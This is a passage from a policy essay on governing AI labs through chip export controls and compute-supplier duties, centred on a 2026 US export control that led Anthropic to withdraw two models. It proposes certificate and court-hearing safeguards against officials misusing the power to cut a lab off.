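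American export rules still apply to American chips after they leave the country. Morrison Foerster explains that the November rule covers these chips even when they are built into a foreign product, however small their share of its value. The rules can therefore reach a neocloud in Norway that runs on Nvidia hardware, but not a Chinese cloud that runs on Chinese chips. A lab that lost access to American compute could move to such a Chinese cloud if it could get enough capacity and adapt its software.

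Other governments may also resist rules that favour American companies. The November rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because buyers there might pass them on. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter files certain reports. The exemption makes some sense in a rule against smuggling, but it would be hard to defend in a safety rule, since having an American parent doesn't make a lab more careful.

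Egan and Heim recommend international alignment and describe how banking achieved it. The G7 countries set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989, and its members now apply common standards and run extra checks on customers from countries that fall short of them. A safety standard would have a better chance of similar support if the United States applied it to its own labs first.

### The export control on Anthropic

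A government that can stop a lab for safety reasons can also misuse that power. The Commerce Department's June 2026 control barred only foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But on 12 June Anthropic announced it was withdrawing both models from everyone, presumably because it couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign.

The reported reason was the weakness in Fable 5's safeguards that Amazon had raised with the White House. That is a legitimate concern for a government, and officials may have known more than they made public.

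There is little published evidence for such a drastic step, though. According to Roytburg, Anthropic maintained that competing models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do the same. If so, a control on Anthropic alone did little to keep the capability from attackers. The control also took a tool from defenders, who use the same models to find weaknesses in their own code. Chris Wysopal, a co-founder of the security company Veracode, said the usual response to such a finding is to tell the developer and let it fix the problem. He also objected that there was "nothing open and public" about how the government was deciding.

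The timing made people suspect retaliation. The administration had been fighting Anthropic since February over its limits on military use. Two days after the models went offline, Pete Hegseth wrote that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon right to have expelled the company. His post is weak evidence of the Commerce Department's reasons, because he ran a different department. But the Commerce Department had published no test that Fable 5 had failed and competing models had passed, so outsiders could not rule out retaliation.

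David Linthicum, a cloud analyst whom Roytburg interviewed, expected the two sides to reconcile within 48 hours and clash again six weeks later. He also thought OpenAI might hesitate before releasing its next model. A lab that can't predict what will trigger a ban may become more cautious in general, but it may also focus on staying friendly with officials. It would have less reason to let outsiders test its models, since their findings could reach the White House.

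A supplier duty would make this kind of intervention easier. With customer records and a shutdown system in place, officials could stop a lab without its cooperation by ordering a few cloud companies to disconnect it. Leaving safety conditions to private companies wouldn't remove the danger, because Hegseth tried in February to turn military contractors against Anthropic without such a law.

Anthropic's proposal would let the government block a model's release, with safeguards against misuse of that power. A supplier law needs similar limits. Officials should be able to order suppliers to refuse a lab only when it lacks a certificate, and an independent agency should issue certificates using published tests that apply to every model of similar capability. A lab that loses its certificate should get written reasons and a court hearing within days. Its existing compute should keep running in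 the meantime unless a judge finds an immediate danger, so that an official with a grudge could delay the lab's next delivery but couldn't immediately shut the lab down.
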